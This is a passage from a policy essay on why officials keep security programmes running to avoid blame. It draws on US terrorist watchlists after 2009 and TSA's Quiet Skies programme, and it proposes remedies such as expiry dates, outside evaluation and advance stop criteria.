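Officials may also overestimate how much blame would hurt them. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, Miller and Reeves report experiments in which people thought better of leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of those who deflected it. That would lower the penalty for blame in the model, although the researchers add that leaders do better still if they avoid the crisis.

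This research supports the direction of the model more than its numbers. It concerns politicians and managers in general. Officials may also have motives other than avoiding blame, since a police chief who believes in her cameras would keep them on even if nobody could blame her for turning them off.

### Watchlists after December 2009

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit with a bomb hidden in his underwear. His name was already in the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), a central US database of suspected terrorists, but nobody had put him on a list that would have kept him off the plane. A failure like this is very likely to attract blame.

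The government then lowered the standard for the no-fly list, and intelligence agencies submitted names to TIDE more diligently, PBS reported. TIDE roughly doubled in a few years to 1.1 million people. An official told The Washington Times (2013) that entry to TIDE now required "less specific derogatory information" about a suspect. By 2012 the no-fly list had also doubled, to 20,000 people, according to HuffPost's *No-Fly List Maintained By FBI Includes Double The U.S. Citizens Since 2009*.

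Harper surmises that watchlists grow because officials fear blame, though he has no survey of officials to support this. An official who comes across a doubtful name and does nothing will be in trouble if that person later carries out an attack. Nominating the person for a watchlist passes the responsibility to someone else, even though it does not start a serious investigation.

The growth fits his explanation, but an official who cared only about passengers' safety might also have lowered the standard, because the bombing attempt exposed a real gap. We could tell the motives apart by looking at what happened next, because someone who wanted safety would check whether the longer lists helped and remove names that added nothing.

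GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012) recommended routine assessments of this kind more than two years after the attempt. An interagency committee was already reviewing the results but gave GAO no details. So the lists had grown well before anyone could show the public what the growth had achieved, which lends some support to Harper's explanation.

### Quiet Skies

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport security, responded to the same attempt by looking for dangerous passengers who weren't on any watchlist. In 2010 it began writing rules that flagged people by details such as age range and the country they were flying from. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes two sets of rules. Silent Partner flagged people on flights into the United States. Quiet Skies, fully operational from April 2012, kept flagging some of them on later flights for a limited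 time.

Passengers flagged under Quiet Skies got a pat-down and a closer search of their bags. From March 2018, air marshals also boarded their flights to watch them, and noted behaviour such as sweating or fidgeting. The Boston Globe made the programme public that July.

TSA tracked how many people were on its lists and how often each rule matched, but it had no full measure of whether the rules worked. It counted the Quiet Skies passengers whom the government later added to the terrorist watchlist. That count left out 93% of the rules, and TSA officials told GAO it was hard to interpret without knowing how often other passengers were added.

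The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published a harsher audit in November 2020. HSToday reported that the audit found TSA had set no goals for Quiet Skies. Air marshals had used passenger data in ways that TSA's privacy guidance ruled out, and TSA did not update the guidance until April 2019. Software faults in 2017 and 2018 had also kept people on the list after they should have been removed.

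TSA's head, David Pekoske, replied that 58 of the travellers flagged between 2014 and 2020 had later been added to the watchlist. He said this made a flagged passenger about 30 times more likely than a random one to pose a high risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TSA program kept surveilling some travelers without reason, audit finds* (2020). Even if he was right, the risk from a flagged passenger would still be tiny. If one passenger in a million is dangerous, 30 in a million flagged passengers would be, and the other 999,970 would be searched needlessly. Being added to a watchlist is also weak evidence that someone was planning an attack.

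Civil-rights groups wanted TSA to end Quiet Skies. In an audit, the inspector general instead recommended central oversight and performance measures, and TSA promised an oversight council by September 2021. The programme ran for four and a half years after the audit.

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the TSA's Quiet Skies surveillance program on 5 June 2025. According to The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*, her department said the program cost $200 million a year, had never stopped a terrorist attack and had served to "target political opponents and benefit political allies". She did not publish the evidence from the internal investigation behind these claims.

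TSA's intelligence office had spent only about $1.2 million on the programme over roughly its first six years, or about $200,000 a year, so her yearly figure is about a thousand times as high. Most of the difference is probably the air marshals' time, since their service had a budget of about $780 million in 2019. If so, the 2018 decision made the programme far more expensive before anyone had shown that its computer list worked.

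The political charge rests largely on the case of Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman who later became director of national intelligence. Senator Rand Paul said that air marshals watched her on at least five flights in 2024, as she grew more critical of the Biden administration (*Examining the Weaponization of the Quiet Skies Program*, 2026, a hearing record from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs). Democrats on his committee replied in HSGAC Minority (2025) that a rule had flagged her automatically because someone on the terrorist watchlist had booked her flight. The match came on 20 July, two days before the television interview that supposedly provoked it. TSA confirmed this in writing under the Trump administration, which had no obvious reason to protect its predecessor.

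Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, called Noem's accusation a lie. He said in *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2025) that officials were scapegoating TSA staff who had followed the law, and that dismantling the agency would make Americans less safe. Thompson is probably right about Gabbard, but Paul also raised cases that her automated match does not explain, including 12 people who Paul said the government had put on a watchlist for removing masks on aircraft.

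An exemption is better evidence of unequal treatment, because few travellers could have appealed to the head of the TSA. A Homeland Security official told CBS News that Senator Jeanne Shaheen's husband came off the list after she spoke to the agency's head, The Hill reported. Her spokesperson said she had not known he was being monitored under the programme.

The model explains the timing fairly well. The programme's lack of demonstrated results was public in 2020, but the people it harmed were then mostly unknown travellers, and by 2025 they included a member of the cabinet. Noem could also blame earlier officials for the programme and take credit for ending it, and she reduced her own exposure by promising that TSA's critical vetting would continue. A simpler explanation is that the new administration disliked a programme it associated with its opponents, even though the air marshals' surveillance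 had begun under Trump's appointees. It isn't possible to tell from one case which explanation is right.

### When caution is sound

The camera example assumes that the cameras hardly ever prevent an attack. Some systems prevent attacks more often, and then leaving them on is the right decision. The next table changes only the chance of prevention and keeps the other invented numbers, including the 30 units of harm.

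| Chance of preventing an attack in a year | Harm prevented | Best for society | What the chief does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | Stop | Keeps it on |
| 3% | 30 | Either | Keeps it on |
| 5% | 50 | Keep | Keeps it on |

A critic who assumes that every cautious official is protecting her career would be wrong about the official in the bottom row. But the official keeps the system running in all three rows, so her choice is no evidence that it works. Someone has to estimate the chance that the system will prevent an attack, which is very difficult when attacks are rare.

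Noem's point that Quiet Skies had stopped no attack does not settle the question either. A programme with a 5% chance of preventing an attack each year would still have about a 51% chance of preventing none in 13 years (0.95¹³). At 0.2% a year, the chance of none would be about 97%. A record of no successes is therefore about twice as likely at the lower rate, which gives the sceptics only weak support. To learn more, an agency has to look at things that happen often, such as what officers find when they search flagged passengers.

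Agencies also sometimes stop systems without an outside order. The NSA suspended its phone-records programme, ICE retired the Hurricane Score, and in April 2019 TSA dropped a Silent Partner rule for lack of current intelligence to support it. These cases are only weak evidence against the model, which predicts that officials will stop a system when they expect little blame. The NSA's programme, for example, was producing little when the agency quietly gave it up. The model would be wrong if officials often switched off popular, well-known systems because of harm to strangers.

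(One can also fit the model to almost any decision by choosing the numbers afterwards. It is more useful for asking what a reform would change.)

### Remedies that change the sum

If a system has an expiry date, the official no longer has to order a stop, and a legislature or court that declines to renew the system shares the blame. Harper similarly suggests that Congress explicitly authorise the TSA programmes it finds cost-effective and withdraw authority from the rest.

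Short deadlines have a mixed record. President Bush kept renewing STELLARWIND, and judges kept renewing the NSA's phone-records programme, but STELLARWIND's March 2004 deadline forced the White House to hear the Justice Department's objections. An expiry date seems to help when the person who must renew a programme has independent information and is willing to refuse. When any one keyholder can stop a system, though, whoever does so takes all the blame, which may make each keyholder wait for another to act.

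Evaluating a program before renewing it gives decision-makers results instead of alert counts and shows them more of the harm. GAO suggested evaluating Quiet Skies with the outcomes of checkpoint searches and the air marshals' reports. ADC (2025), an Arab American civil-rights group, wanted TSA and the border agency to record every screening and its outcome. Senator Gary Peters had proposed a bill to give Congress such data. His committee passed it, but he said every Republican member had voted against it.

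Quiet Skies also shows why the evaluation has to come before the renewal. Two official reviews found that TSA couldn't demonstrate results, but TSA could answer both with plans for better management because the programme didn't have to pass a test to continue. Moynihan and Nielsen's finding suggests that someone outside the agency should do the evaluation, since managers have little to gain from it.

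If an agency sets stop criteria in advance, an official who shuts a system down can say she followed a rule. A police force might agree, before it buys the cameras, to suspend them if fewer than one alert in 50 leads to the right person for two quarters in a row. If the rule cut the chief's chance of being blamed for stopping from 5% to 2%, her expected loss from stopping would fall from 5 to 2, below the expected loss of 3 from leaving the cameras on.

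TSA had a modest version of this. Its officials aimed to support every rule with intelligence no more than a year old, and the rule they dropped in 2019 had failed that test. This is weak evidence for larger systems, because hardly anyone outside TSA would have noticed the loss of one rule. TSA officials also estimated that about 90% of rule changes took effect on spoken approval and were documented afterwards, although they could recall only one real emergency in three years. Because an agency can be this relaxed about its own procedures, someone outside the programme would have to hold it to its criteria.

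Protecting staff who dissent makes it harder for a manager to claim she did not know about a problem. It also makes her bear more of the consequences of any harm, provided the complaint reaches someone who can act on it. In August 2024, ten months before Noem ended Quiet Skies, air marshals made protected disclosures to Congress about waste in their service. Leavitt (2025), in *Testimony of Tristan Leavitt*, spoke for the group that represents several of these marshals.

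One of its clients, Mark Crowder, testified that while monitoring flights in July 2021, he found his wife flagged as a domestic terrorist. Such systems very rarely harm an insider directly, yet even Crowder testified in public only after the programme had ended. The marshals gave Congress evidence it would otherwise have lacked, but it was a new administration that decided to end the programme.

Stopping a system disrupts work less when staff have practised working without it. A police force could switch its cameras off for a few unannounced days each quarter and have officers look for wanted people by other means. Its staff would keep their skills, and the chief would learn how much slower the work becomes. If she chose the days at random, she could also compare arrests with and without the cameras. Terrorist attacks are too rare for such a test to reveal more than very little about them,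 but it could settle whether the cameras help to find robbers.
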